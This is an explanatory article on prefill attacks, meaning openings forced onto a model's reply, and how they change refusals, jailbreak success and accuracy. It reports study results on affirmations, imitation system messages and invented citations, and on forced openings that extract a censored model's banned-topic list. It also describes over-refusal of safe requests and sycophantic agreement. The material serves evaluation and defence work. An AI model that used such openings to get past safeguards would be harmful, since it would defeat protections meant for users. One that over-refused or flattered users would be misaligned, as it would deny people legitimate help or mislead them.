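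The harmless set measures how often the model refuses harmless requests (over-refusal), and it works best when those requests resemble harmful ones. XSTest, another public collection, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones in similar language, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Without a harmless set, an apology would score best as an opening, because every refusal would count as a success.

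The tester sends each request three ways: with the opening being tested, with a neutral opening and with no opening. The model version, template, sampling settings and length limit stay the same.

The baseline without an opening needs as many tries as all the openings combined. Models usually pick their tokens with some randomness, so a model that nearly always refuses a request will occasionally comply. If each try independently has a chance p of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, that chance is about 5% for five tries and 69% for 115. Someone who compares 115 openings with a single plain try will therefore blame the openings for harmful answers that repetition alone can produce.

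The neutral opening shows how much of a change comes from having any text at the start of the reply. Almost any inserted text makes refusals rarer. In Kwon's experiments, harmless openings cut refusals of harmful requests to between 0% and 7%, about as far as "Sure, here is" did. Judged by refusals alone, all of these openings would look equally dangerous, although the opening described earlier that promised a poem led to no harmful instructions.

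The scorer, usually another language model, should receive the request and only the text the tested model generated after the opening. If the scorer is also given the opening, it may count a supplied "Sure, here is" as compliance or a supplied apology as a refusal. Refusal and harm need separate labels, because a reply can contain both or neither. Some replies from Kwon's models included a remark that the request was illegal and then gave the procedure anyway.

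The tester should also decide in advance what counts as a harmful reply. Yang and colleagues reprint the instructions for the judge used with HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. Those instructions tell the judge not to count vague or very short answers as harmful. In a check with a second judge, Yang and colleagues counted an empty reply as safe if the request was harmful and as a refusal if it was harmless. Under that rule, a defence that makes the model return only empty replies scores well on safety and badly on over-refusal.

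Small request sets produce imprecise estimates of an opening's success rate. With 179 requests and a true success rate near 50%, sampling error alone is about 7 percentage points in either direction. If an opening fails on all 179, its true success rate could still be almost 2%.

### Two success rates, worked on ten requests

A tester who tries several openings can summarise the results in two ways. The best-single-opening rate is the share of requests on which the most successful opening gets a harmful answer. The any-opening rate is the share of requests on which at least one opening does. If S(r, o) is 1 when opening o succeeds on request r and 0 when it fails, then:

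best-single-opening rate = maximum over o of [average over r of S(r, o)]

any-opening rate = average over r of [maximum over o of S(r, o)]

The invented results below are for ten harmful requests, three openings and three plain tries. A tick marks a harmful answer.

| Request | Opening A | Opening B | Opening C | Plain try 1 | Plain try 2 | Plain try 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | – |
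| 2 | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – |
| 5 | – | ✓ | – | – | – | – |
| 6 | – | ✓ | – | – | – | – |
| 7 | – | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ |
| 8 | – | – | ✓ | – | – | – |
| 9 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 10 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Opening B works on the most requests, so the best-single-opening rate is 50%. At least one opening works on each of requests 1 to 8, so the any-opening rate is 80%. Opening C is the weakest but adds 10 percentage points to the any-opening rate, because it is the only one that works on request 8.

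The best single try without a fixed opening succeeds on 10% of requests, and at least one such try succeeds on 20%. The openings raise these rates to 50% and 80%. Comparing the 80% with a single plain try would overstate the effect, because the 80% counts a request as a success if any of several tries works.

The any-opening rate applies to an attacker who keeps trying different openings, and the best-single rate applies to one who reuses the opening that works most often. A deployer who attaches one fixed opening to every request only needs to compare that opening's rate with the baseline. Testing more openings can raise the any-opening rate but never lower it, so a rate from three openings is not comparable with one from 23.

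### Fifty open models

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine of FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, published the largest test of this kind in February 2026. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* covers 50 open-weight models from six providers and 23 classes of opening, including plain affirmations, invented citations and imitation system messages.

For each of ClearHarm's 179 requests, the researchers prepared five versions of each of 23 classes of opening, for a total of 115 openings. They also sent each request 115 times with no opening and split those replies into 23 groups of five, so that the baseline had the same structure as the attack. A class counted as successful on a request if any of its five versions worked, so the study's best-single rate is the success rate of the best class with five tries per request.

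Two judge models scored the replies without seeing the openings. One rated how much each reply would help someone do harm, from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as a success. The other labelled each reply as harmful or not harmful. The main results count a reply only if both judges agreed.

The paper focuses on six large recent models. Without an opening, most refused fairly reliably, although the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests at least once in 115 tries. The most effective class of openings succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next Instruct. When success with any opening counted, the rate approached 100% for all five. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant, with rates of about 32% for the most effective class and 75% for any opening.

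For comparison, Struppek and colleagues also tested versions of three of these models with weights edited to remove refusals. Those versions gave harmful answers to between 78% and 98% of the requests. An attacker with a stock of prepared openings gets a harmful answer about as often without editing the weights.

Larger models were no safer. The results for the seven sizes of Qwen3 in the study show this most clearly:

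| Qwen3 model (parameters) | Any try, no opening | Any opening | Best group of five, no opening | Best class of opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 75% | 92% | 55% | 82% |
| 1.7 billion | 60% | 93% | 41% | 80% |
| 4 billion | 32% | 92% | 14% | 74% |
| 8 billion | 42% | 95% | 18% | 69% |
| 14 billion | 40% | 96% | 16% | 55% |
| 30 billion | 23% | 90% | 11% | 53% |
| 32 billion | 66% | 98% | 28% | 82% |

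Most of the larger models refuse more reliably than the two smallest when no opening is supplied, but the any-opening rate is at least 90% at every size. The rate for the best single class falls steadily up to 14 billion parameters, but at 32 billion it is back at the smallest model's level. Struppek and colleagues conclude that training matters more than parameter count.

The any-opening rate is a poor measure of what openings add when a model already gives harmful answers without them. The base version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters answered 97% of requests harmfully at least once in 115 tries without an opening, so openings could add at most 3 percentage points. On the same model, the best group of five tries without an opening produced harmful answers to 43% of requests, while the best class of opening did so for 93%.

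The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of model. For the 14-billion Qwen3, the best class scored 91% according to one judge and 98% according to the other. When a reply counted only if both judges flagged it, the best rate dropped to 55%. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without its scoring rule.

Success rates differed widely between classes of opening. Across the six large models, imitations of a system message succeeded on an average of 74% of requests, and invented citations on 68%. Openings that garbled the text, for example by reversing words, did poorly. No class did well on every model. For example, openings that started the requested instructions averaged 67% but ranged from 12% on one model to 96% on another.

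With generic affirmations, which agree to help without naming the subject, the model gave harmful answers to 19.6% of requests on average, compared with 47.1% for affirmations that named what the user had asked for. A deployer's fixed greeting is generic, since it has to suit every request. That makes it less dangerous, but 19.6% is still high when the model should have refused every request, even if it would have answered some of them without an opening.

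For models with a reasoning stage, the researchers mostly placed the opening at the start of the reasoning. Several models then wrote the harmful material in their reasoning but refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these replies as successes because anyone who reads the full output sees the material. A deployer who never shows users the reasoning might reasonably score the final answer separately. Some reasoning models resisted the general-purpose openings fairly well, but openings written for a specific model worked better. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored opening raised the highest success rate from about 32% to 55%.

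Most of the requests are for general information and need little reasoning, so the results may not carry over to specialised technical questions. The researchers also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, which would have required sensitive expertise. A manual inspection found that the judges made a few errors in both directions, too few to change the overall pattern. The openings also affected scores in mathematics and science, which matters when choosing an opening for accuracy.

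### Two results for "Sure" that seem to conflict

Kwon found that four small models refused at most 5% of harmful requests when their replies began with "Sure, here is". In the FAR.AI study, a generic affirmation led to a harmful answer only about one time in five. Both results can be right, partly because Kwon measured refusals and the FAR.AI study measured harmful answers.

Kwon counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list and counted everything else as compliance, including evasions and nonsense. Struppek and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if two judges both found it harmful and one of them rated it as substantial help. These rules can give very different results. For the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, Kwon found that 76% of replies after "Sure, here is" passed as compliance, but only 16% contained step-by-step harmful content.

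Scoring cannot explain the whole gap, because some of Kwon's models did comply with harmful requests. An automated check that missed some harmful replies still found step-by-step harmful content in 36 of the 50 replies Kwon sampled from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so a strict judge would also have recorded a high success rate there. The models in the FAR.AI average are newer and much larger. Size gave no consistent protection within model families, so their training probably accounts for more of the difference than their size.

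The openings and the requests also differ. "Sure, here is" breaks off where an answer has to follow, while the FAR.AI example of a generic affirmation is a complete sentence that a refusal can naturally follow. Kwon used AdvBench, and the FAR.AI figures come from ClearHarm. Nobody has run the same opening on both sets of models with both scoring rules, so we don't know how much each cause contributes.

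### Small changes to the wording

*Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) tested how much an unskilled attacker gains by varying the standard affirmation. The researchers wrote three simple versions and ran each once on 100 AdvBench requests. Another language model judged whether each reply complied.

On Qwen3-8B, the standard version succeeded on 61% of requests. A version with the same words but different punctuation and a final line break succeeded on 98%. The same change made little difference on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B. The standard version succeeded on about 75% of requests on Llama, so a tester who tried only that version would have ranked Qwen as safer than Llama.

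The any-opening rate, which counts a request as lost if any of the three versions worked, was 99% for Qwen, 90% for Llama and 22% for Gemma. Combining versions helps more when they fail on different requests. On all 520 AdvBench requests, the best single version reached 77% on Llama and the combination reached 88%. On Qwen, the combination was only one percentage point higher than the best version, but 38 points higher than the standard one. Trying all three helps an attacker most when they don't know in advance which version suits a model.

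Without an opening, all three models refused more than 93% of the requests. Qwen complied least often without an opening and most often with one, so a high refusal rate in ordinary testing is no evidence that a model will resist an opening. Gemma often began to comply and then refused, sometimes in the middle of an incoherent passage.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also noticed that none of the three models naturally begins a reply with "Sure", even to a harmless request. They suggest that an opening closer to a model's usual style may work better, and advise developers to test defences against a range of openings. Such tests need little computing, since all their runs with openings, including the judging, took about seven hours on a single A100 graphics processor.

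### Closed models

A tester can measure how an opening affects a closed model only if the model's API accepts one. In *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested five closed models whose APIs did, all from early 2025 or before, and the open DeepSeek V3. All six have since been superseded. The table gives the share of AdvBench's 520 requests for which a judge model found a harmful answer.

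| Model | Irrelevant opening | Fixed affirmative opening | Opening rewritten after each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9% | 91.0% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.4% | 57.1% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.2% | 48.7% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 1.9% | 36.5% | 85.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.5% | 12.1% | 22.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.2% | 4.0% | 12.2% |

The irrelevant opening is the control, so the gap between the first two columns measures the effect of the affirmation. That gap ranges from 83 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last column is harder to interpret because a second language model kept rewriting the opening until a version worked or the attempts ran out. Some of the extra successes may come from the repeated attempts, which the irrelevant opening did not get.

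In another control, the researchers asked the model in the prompt to begin with the affirmative phrase, without inserting it into the reply themselves. That worked on at most 1.2% of requests. The phrase has almost no effect when the model can decline to write it, compared with a large effect when it is already in the reply.

The low figures for the Claude models may partly reflect a filter outside the model. Li and colleagues report that Claude's replies to the rewritten openings often stopped after a few words, as if something had detected harmful text and cut them off. A test through an API measures the whole service, so it can't separate the effects of the model's training from those of the provider's filters.

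The study also scored replies by matching text strings. For the fixed opening, this gave a higher figure than the judge model for Gemini 2.0 Flash (66% against 49%) and a lower one for Gemini 2.0 Pro (29% against 37%).

Some providers have since blocked such openings. Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, lists OpenAI, Amazon's Bedrock service and, for Claude 4.6, Anthropic among these providers. In tests, Do still found closed models vulnerable through services that accept these openings.

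### An apology, a "Sure" and two kinds of "Okay"

Attackers choose openings for their effect on refusals, but a deployer's opening may change refusals unintentionally. The clearest evidence comes from Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They gave the base model Olmo-3-7B the 450 XSTest prompts in a plain user-and-assistant layout and sampled eight replies to each. WildGuard, a chat moderation model, labelled every reply for refusal and harm.

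| Opening | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Harmful replies to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| An apology | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |
| "Sure" and a comma | 17.7% | 3.6% | 56.5% |
| A space, "Okay" and a comma | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| A full stop, a blank line, "Okay" and a comma | 81.9% | 4.3% | 0.2% |

Opening replies with the apology nearly eliminated harmful ones, but the model also refused about nine in ten safe requests. In one set of eight replies, it declined seven times to explain how to kill a Python process.

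The two forms of "Okay," differ only in what comes before the word, which is a space in one and a full stop with a blank line in the other. With the space, 42.4% of replies to unsafe requests were harmful, well above the rate with no opening. With the full stop and blank line, 0.2% were harmful. Removing the comma changed almost nothing in either case.

Wang and colleagues trace the difference to training data. In a late stage of Olmo's training, "Okay" began 83% of the artificial examples of step-by-step reasoning. After the blank-line form, the model tends to write in that style. Its replies start by discussing what the user is asking, and one described the request as serious and illegal before the refusal. These replies were about 600 tokens long. Replies after the space averaged about 140 tokens, and the harmful ones gave instructions immediately.

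Contrary to the procedure described above, WildGuard's input included the openings, so it may have counted some supplied apologies as refusals or treated a supplied "Sure" as a sign of compliance. This probably doesn't explain the gap between the two forms of "Okay", since the visible word is the same. The harmful label also includes replies that only repeat the request or start to comply.

The blank-line form had a protective effect on Olmo, but it made the base versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 14 billion parameters refuse fewer unsafe requests. The apology and "Sure" each had much the same effect on those models as on Olmo.

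A deployer might add "Okay," to every reply because it sounds friendly. On Olmo, the version with a space would have raised harmful replies by 15 points and refusals of safe requests from 5.5% to 9.2%. The product would have become both less safe and less helpful, though nothing in the wording suggests either effect. A trained chat model should react less strongly than a base model, but the 19.6% average for generic affirmations in the FAR.AI study came from trained models.

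The deployer should therefore test the exact string, including spaces and line breaks, on the exact model, and repeat the test whenever either changes. Even removing a stray blank line changes the opening. If the greeting is only for the user's benefit, the interface can display it without adding it to the model's token sequence, so it cannot affect refusals.

### Political refusals in DeepSeek-R1

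An opening can also affect refusals unrelated to safety. When DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025, users noticed that it would not say what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and offered to talk about mathematics or coding instead. Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, started the model's reasoning with a three-word claim to know the answer. The model then drew on information it already had to describe the protesters' demands, the declaration of martial law, the army's use of force and casualties estimated in the thousands.

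The researchers then tried an opening in which the model appeared to recall a rule against sensitive subjects and began a numbered list of them. In English, the model listed specific topics, including Falun Gong and independence for Tibet and Taiwan. In Chinese, it listed broad categories, such as misconduct by the government or the Communist Party.

Rager and Bau caution that they do not fully understand how these lists relate to the model's behaviour. The opening asserts that a list exists, so the model might produce a plausible one whether or not its training contained anything similar. Such an opening can therefore suggest what to look for, but can't confirm that the list is accurate.

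Their follow-up, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025), addresses this weakness. It still uses a forced opening to collect candidate topics, but then checks each one without the opening. The model writes six requests about the topic and then tries to answer them. If it refuses at least half, the topic counts as refused.

The researchers first tried the method on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers published its safety training data. It found 83% of the 36 topics that the model had learned to refuse. Simply asking the model to list them found 77%, with fewer prompts. On DeepSeek-R1-70B, a smaller relative of R1, the forced opening found politically sensitive topics that direct questions had missed. On a version that the company Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship, political refusals reappeared after the weights were compressed to 8 bits.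 A host that compresses a model may therefore need to repeat its refusal tests.

Rager and colleagues also tested whether an empty reasoning stage causes refusals, which matters because some templates insert one. In a balanced set of 300 replies from R1-70B, 96% of the refusals had empty reasoning, but only 60% of the replies with empty reasoning were refusals. When the researchers forced empty reasoning on 100 harmless requests, the model refused three. So although empty reasoning often accompanies refusals, it seldom causes the model to refuse harmless requests. The researchers did not force it on the sensitive topics, where the effect could be larger.

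Whether R1 seems censored depends partly on whether the tester reads its reasoning or only its final answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), a separate audit, compares the two on 99 frequently censored topics. On nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more words connected with the topic than the answer did. An audit that scores only the final answer would miss material that appears in the reasoning but is left out of the answer.

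### Openings that agree with the user

Deployers may also want openings that praise or agree with the user, such as "Great question" or "You're right". Such an opening could lead the model to endorse a false claim. The closest evidence is about the friendliness of the prompt and of the training, not openings.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) varies the framing of the prompt. On topics chosen to elicit flattery, the model agreed with 93% of the opinions put to it when the prompt read like a chat with a friend, 5% when the prompt was neutral, and 2% when it asked for an expert's honest assessment. A social cue can therefore have a very large effect on agreement, at least when it comes from the user's side.

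*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared existing models with versions given extra training to sound warm. When users stated a false belief, the warm versions' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When users also expressed emotion, the difference was 12.1 points. It was still 6.8 points on the original questions, which included no false belief, so agreeing with the user explains only part of the increase in errors.

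An opening might have a weaker effect than training a model to be warm, because it changes a few tokens and not the weights. It might also have a stronger effect, because "You're right" commits the reply to a judgement before the model has examined the claim. A simple, direct test would use questions with known answers, with the user stating the correct answer in one version and a wrong answer in another. The model would reply to each version with the affirming opening, with a neutral opening and with no opening.

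Praise and agreement need separate labels. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who correctly believes that 18 − 12 = 6. A model that calls this an insightful question and then answers 6 has flattered the user without making a mistake. The tester should report agreement with true claims beside agreement with false ones, because an opening that makes the model contradict every user would also reduce agreement with false claims. The scorer should again see only the text after the opening. If the opening is "You're right", the tester should measure whether the model goes on to defend the false claim or takes the agreement back.

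## Choosing an opening that keeps answers accurate

An opening can leave a model's refusals unchanged and still make its answers much more or much less accurate. Most of the effect depends on how the opening changes the model's reasoning. Some openings only set the format of the reply, while others lead the model to work through the problem, skip that work, or state the answer immediately. Researchers often measure the effect on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems with known answers, and report pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct.

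### Openings that only set the format

Deployers start replies with line breaks, headings or the curly brace of a JSON object to make the replies easier to display or for a program to read. These openings can affect accuracy even though they contain no hint about the answer. Wang and colleagues tested several short openings on MATH-500 with Olmo-3-7B, the base model they also used in the refusal tests, and found large effects on accuracy.

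| Opening | Correct answers | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 4,779 |
| Full stop, one line break | 26.2% | 3,528 |
| Full stop, blank line | 76.6% | 6,488 |
| Full stop, one line break, "Okay" | 70.6% | 8,519 |
| Full stop, blank line, "Okay" | 76.9% | 6,700 |
| A space and "Okay" | 74.9% | 7,297 |

Starting the reply with a full stop and one line break lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, while a full stop and two line breaks raised it by 35. The difference comes from how the model tends to continue after each opening. The prompt ended without a full stop, so most replies began with one, followed by a new line or a new paragraph. After a blank line, 95% of replies continued with "Okay" and started to reason. After a single line break, the most common next words were "Answer" and "Problem", and those replies were correct only 14% and 1% of the time, respectively.

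Trained chat models seem less sensitive to the opening. In the accuracy tests of *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, most openings barely changed the MATH-500 scores of two Qwen3-Next models, and a few raised them slightly. The losses came mainly from openings that reversed the text, broke it up with punctuation or began the reply as code. A deployer would not reverse the text but might use something close to the code opening.

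JSON adds another risk because the model writes an object's fields in order. If the first field holds the answer, the model has to answer before writing any reasoning, which makes the opening brace an answer-first opening. A developer can avoid this by putting a reasoning field before the answer field.

This kind of fault is easy to miss because the replies still have the right format, so a check that only confirms valid JSON will pass them all. Average length is easy to measure and can be a warning sign. The harmful line break made Olmo's replies about a quarter shorter. But detecting a change in accuracy requires questions with known answers.

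### Openings that lead a model to reason

Some models can reason well but often don't. An opening that starts them reasoning can help, but finding one is difficult. Wang and colleagues developed a method for finding such openings without reference answers, so it can be used on tasks that have none.

The method begins by collecting openings that the model is already likely to write. Over 30 training problems, a search extends the most probable beginnings one token at a time and keeps 20 openings of one or two tokens. For each opening and each problem, the model then writes 16 replies, and a program extracts the final answers. The method measures how much those answers disagree, using Shannon entropy:

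H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of the 16 replies that give answer a, and all missing answers count as one answer. The entropy H is 0 bits if all 16 replies agree, 1 bit if they split evenly between two answers, and 4 bits if they all differ. The method discards any opening that raises the rate of missing answers by more than 10 percentage points, then picks the remaining opening with the lowest average entropy.

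The opening chosen for Olmo-3-7B was a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". Replies with this opening had an average entropy of 0.44 bits, compared with 1.46 without an opening. The researchers scored 500 openings on MATH-500, and this one came eighth, 1.1 points below the best.

Agreement is still only a proxy for accuracy, since 16 replies can agree on a wrong answer. An opening with a line break and "Problem" had the fifth-lowest entropy of Olmo's 20 candidates, at 0.80 bits, yet only 6.3% of the answers after it on MATH-500 were correct. In one such reply, the model restated the task and listed the steps of a solution without calculating anything. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method ranked the end-of-text marker first, and only 0.3% of the answers after it were correct. That model gave no readable answer in 94% of its replies even without an opening, so the check for missing answers was of little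 use. Testing an opening on even a few dozen questions with known answers would reveal accuracy this low.

The chosen opening raised Olmo's accuracy on every test. The table compares Olmo using this opening with a released version of the same model that its developers had trained further by reinforcement learning.

| Test | Base model, no opening | Base model with the opening | Reinforcement-learned version |
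|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| HumanEval, programming | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% |

On three of these tests, the two tokens therefore matched or beat a full course of training, but on AIME, the hardest, they closed only about half the gap. The opening mainly makes the model more reliable and does little to help it solve new problems. Without any opening, Olmo solved 94% of the MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 tries, and the opening raised that only to about 95%.

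Reinforcement learning seems to work partly by making the model more likely to start with this opening. In a training run by Wang and colleagues, the probability that Olmo began with it rose from 14% to 65%. The researchers then had either the base model or the trained model write the beginning of a reply, up to two tokens past the first blank line, and had the other model finish it. The base model was right 77.7% of the time when it continued the trained model's beginnings, while the trained model was right only 43.7% of the time when it continued the base model's. In the earlier factorisation, training had changed p(c | x), the choice of opening, far more than p(y | x, c), the continuation.

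Qwen3-14B's base version also did better at math when its answers began with "Alright" and a comma. Its MATH-500 score rose from 72.2% to 86.6%, close to the 86.8% scored by the version trained with reinforcement learning. But the same opening lowered its programming score from 86.3% to 82.6%, so a deployer whose product handles several kinds of task needs to test the opening on each of them.

### Length, position and wording

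The opening lengthened Olmo's replies from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700 on average, and the extra tokens alone might explain the gain. However, several results suggest that length isn't the main cause. Some openings produced replies twice that long but still scored below no opening at all. Ten openings containing randomly chosen tokens all lengthened the replies but scored only 27% to 47%. When Wang and colleagues cut every reply off at the same length, those with the reasoning opening scored higher at limits of 1,000 tokens and above.

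Without a fixed opening, the base model had to answer nine times and take a majority vote to match a single reply that had one. This used 6.7 times as many tokens.

The words have to come early in the reply. When the researchers inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of Olmo's replies, accuracy rose from 38% to about 70%, but inserting it at the start of any paragraph from the third to the sixth lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%. The late insertions pushed the model's activations towards those typical of reasoning text, but the shift soon faded. Software that adds such a phrase partway through a reply, perhaps after a standard introduction, may therefore make answers less accurate.

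Two longer, more explicit openings scored higher than no opening but lower than the two-token ones. An automatic optimiser with access to the correct answers wrote both. For Olmo, it produced a nine-token sentence about analysing the problem carefully, which scored 67.0%. For Qwen3-14B, it produced 64 tokens of detailed advice on method, which scored 79.3%. The optimiser ran only once per model, so another run might have produced a better opening.

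When a reasoning opening fails, the replies often hit the length limit before they reach an answer. Even the successful opening raised the share of Olmo's replies cut off this way from 12% to 16%, under a generous limit of 31,744 tokens. A product with a tighter limit would lose more answers. The tester should count missing answers separately from wrong ones, because a higher limit may fix the missing ones.

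### How "chicken" became a cue for reasoning

Liu and colleagues suspected that words such as "Okay" get their effect from training data, and Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the data. "Okay" opens most of the artificial reasoning examples in the late training stage of Olmo-3-7B. Wang and colleagues started from the checkpoint before that stage and repeated a tenth of it, 10 billion tokens, on different versions of the text, keeping the data order and random seed the same.

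One version of the training text had "chicken" in place of every "okay". A model trained on the original text scored 2.4% on MATH-500 when its replies began with a blank line and "Chicken". The model trained on the edited text scored 37.2%, almost the same as with "Okay" (38.3%). When asked for the factors of ab + 5b + 2a + 10, with "Chicken" as the opening, the first model made up a puzzle about chicken nuggets, while the second factored the expression and checked its work. The second model still used "chicken" for birds and food elsewhere. Running the whole late stage of training, 100 billion tokens, on the edited text raised the score with "Chicken" to 76.9%.

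"Okay" still improved accuracy after the edit removed it from this stage's data. It had already done so before the stage began, so the model had probably learned the association earlier. The researchers destroyed the association with another edit, which changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in a large set of short questions and answers. After training on that data, the model responded to "Okay" by writing an unrelated question and answering it. Its MATH-500 score with that opening dropped to 0.2%, compared with 26.7% without an opening.

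Similar edits worked on SmolLM3-3B, a smaller open model, even when reasoning examples made up only 0.55% of the training tokens. Prompt instructions can acquire an effect in the same way. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in Olmo's training text, the model scored 17% on MATH-500 when told to "Think duck duck goose", up from 6%. It scored 15% when told to "Think step by step".

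These experiments are unusually strong evidence that training data causes the difference, because only the data changed between runs. For deployers, this means an opening's effect is specific to a model version. A developer who changes the training data can strengthen, remove or reverse the effect without meaning to, and with no visible change to the template.

### Where the gain disappears

Most of these results come from base models, which few products use directly, and openings do not help some of them. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. Its best score with the plain prompt was 2.0%. With four worked examples in the prompt, it scored 18.7% without an opening and lower with every opening they tried. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already writes out its solutions, gained only two or three points from the best openings and lost about three from the opening that had helped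 Olmo so much.

Chat models that already reason have little left to gain from a fixed opening. The researchers added a blank line and "Okay" at the start of the reply, or after the think tags if the template inserts them.

| Model | MATH-500 without "Okay" | MATH-500 with "Okay" |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B Instruct | 92.1% | 93.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B Think | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 95.8% | 95.8% |
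| Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 87.3% | 93.5% |

An opening that helps a base model can make a chat model less accurate. Openings that ended in "To" had helped the base versions of Qwen3, but with reasoning on, they lowered the chat versions' scores by 10 and 7 points and cut their replies to about a third of the usual length.

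The effect of an opening can also depend on the prompt, so the test has to use the product's own prompt. With the prompt used in its reinforcement learning, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored about the same without an opening (89.7%) as with one (89.8%). With a differently worded prompt, it scored 54.3% without an opening and 92.4% with one.

### Openings that skip the reasoning stage

Deployers suppress reasoning to save time and money, but this can reduce accuracy. In the table's Qwen3 results, turning reasoning off lowered the MATH-500 score by 11.6 points on the 4-billion-parameter model and by 9.5 on the 14-billion-parameter one. Adding "Okay" after the empty block recovered about two thirds of the loss but roughly doubled the length of the replies. The model was then reasoning in the visible answer, which reduced the savings.

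The loss of accuracy can be far larger. In *To Think or Not to Think*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues added an empty reasoning block to the templates of seven open reasoning models, most of them versions or derivatives of DeepSeek-R1. All seven then skipped their reasoning on at least 90% of the AIME 2024 problems, and reply length and accuracy both fell by about 80% in relative terms. When asked how many r's are in "strawberry", one model correctly answered three using more than 300 tokens, but with the empty block it used about ten and answered two.

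Two differences probably explain why Qwen3 lost so much less. AIME problems are harder than most of MATH-500 and depend more on long reasoning. Qwen3's developers also trained it to answer after an empty block, which is unfamiliar input for a model without that training. The two sets of results don't show how much each difference contributes.

Results from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B show the role of wording more clearly. Struppek and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning stage, then started the final answer with an opening from one of their 23 classes. Almost every class lowered the model's MATH-500 score from its normal 96.2%, by between 10 and 54 points. The reasoning stage was always empty, so the opening's wording must account for much of the spread. Imitation system messages lowered the score by 17.4 points and invented citations by 37.7. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions,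 the average loss was 14.8 points.

GPT-OSS lost much less accuracy when the opening let it keep its reasoning stage. With an opening written in the style of the model's own reasoning, its score fell by 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on the science questions. The Qwen3-Next models also kept reasoning after the opening, and they mostly kept their accuracy. An attacker who skips a model's reasoning may therefore get a compliant but less competent reply, although many harmful requests need recall more than reasoning.

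Skipping reasoning need not reduce accuracy when the task is easy or the model has already reasoned enough. Zhu and colleagues propose a monitor, either a small model or a set of rules, that processes the request and the reasoning as it appears. When the monitor classifies further reasoning as unnecessary, the software inserts the closing tag and the model answers. They report that this greatly reduces token use while preserving output quality. This differs from a fixed opening because the software decides case by case. The first-word swaps by Liu and colleagues likewise shortened reasoning on school mathematics with little loss of accuracy.

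Suppressing reasoning can go wrong in two ways. It can work too well, so that replies to hard questions become short, confident and more often wrong, while replies to easy questions look fine. An average over mixed traffic can hide this, so the tester should report hard questions separately. The suppression can also fail to work. Struppek and colleagues found that newer Qwen models largely ignored an inserted end-of-reasoning tag and reasoned anyway. Accuracy then holds up, but the deployer pays for reasoning that the settings were supposed to turn off. The tester can tell the two faults apart by counting output tokens.

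### Openings that ask for the answer first

Answer-first openings suit products that need a label, a number, or a yes or no, and they keep replies short. But on problems that take several steps, they force the model to answer before it has done the steps. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Olmo was asked how many students a school has if two thirds of them, 834 students, take music. When its reply began with a line break and "Answer", the model wrote 1,002 and stopped after five tokens. When the reply began with a blank line and "Okay", the model worked through the problem in 335 tokens and reached the correct total, 1,251.

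The first token of an answer matters even more for factual questions, which require little reasoning. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, asked 16 open models factual questions without letting them look anything up. In a second run, they supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model write the rest. For answers at least two tokens long, supplying the first token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors.

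Some of that gain comes from the hint itself, since anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with P could guess Paris. To account for this, the researchers compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that suited the same type of question and to which the model gave about the same probability. Four models continued the correct token with more confidence in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This suggests that they often had some knowledge of the answer but failed to produce its first token.

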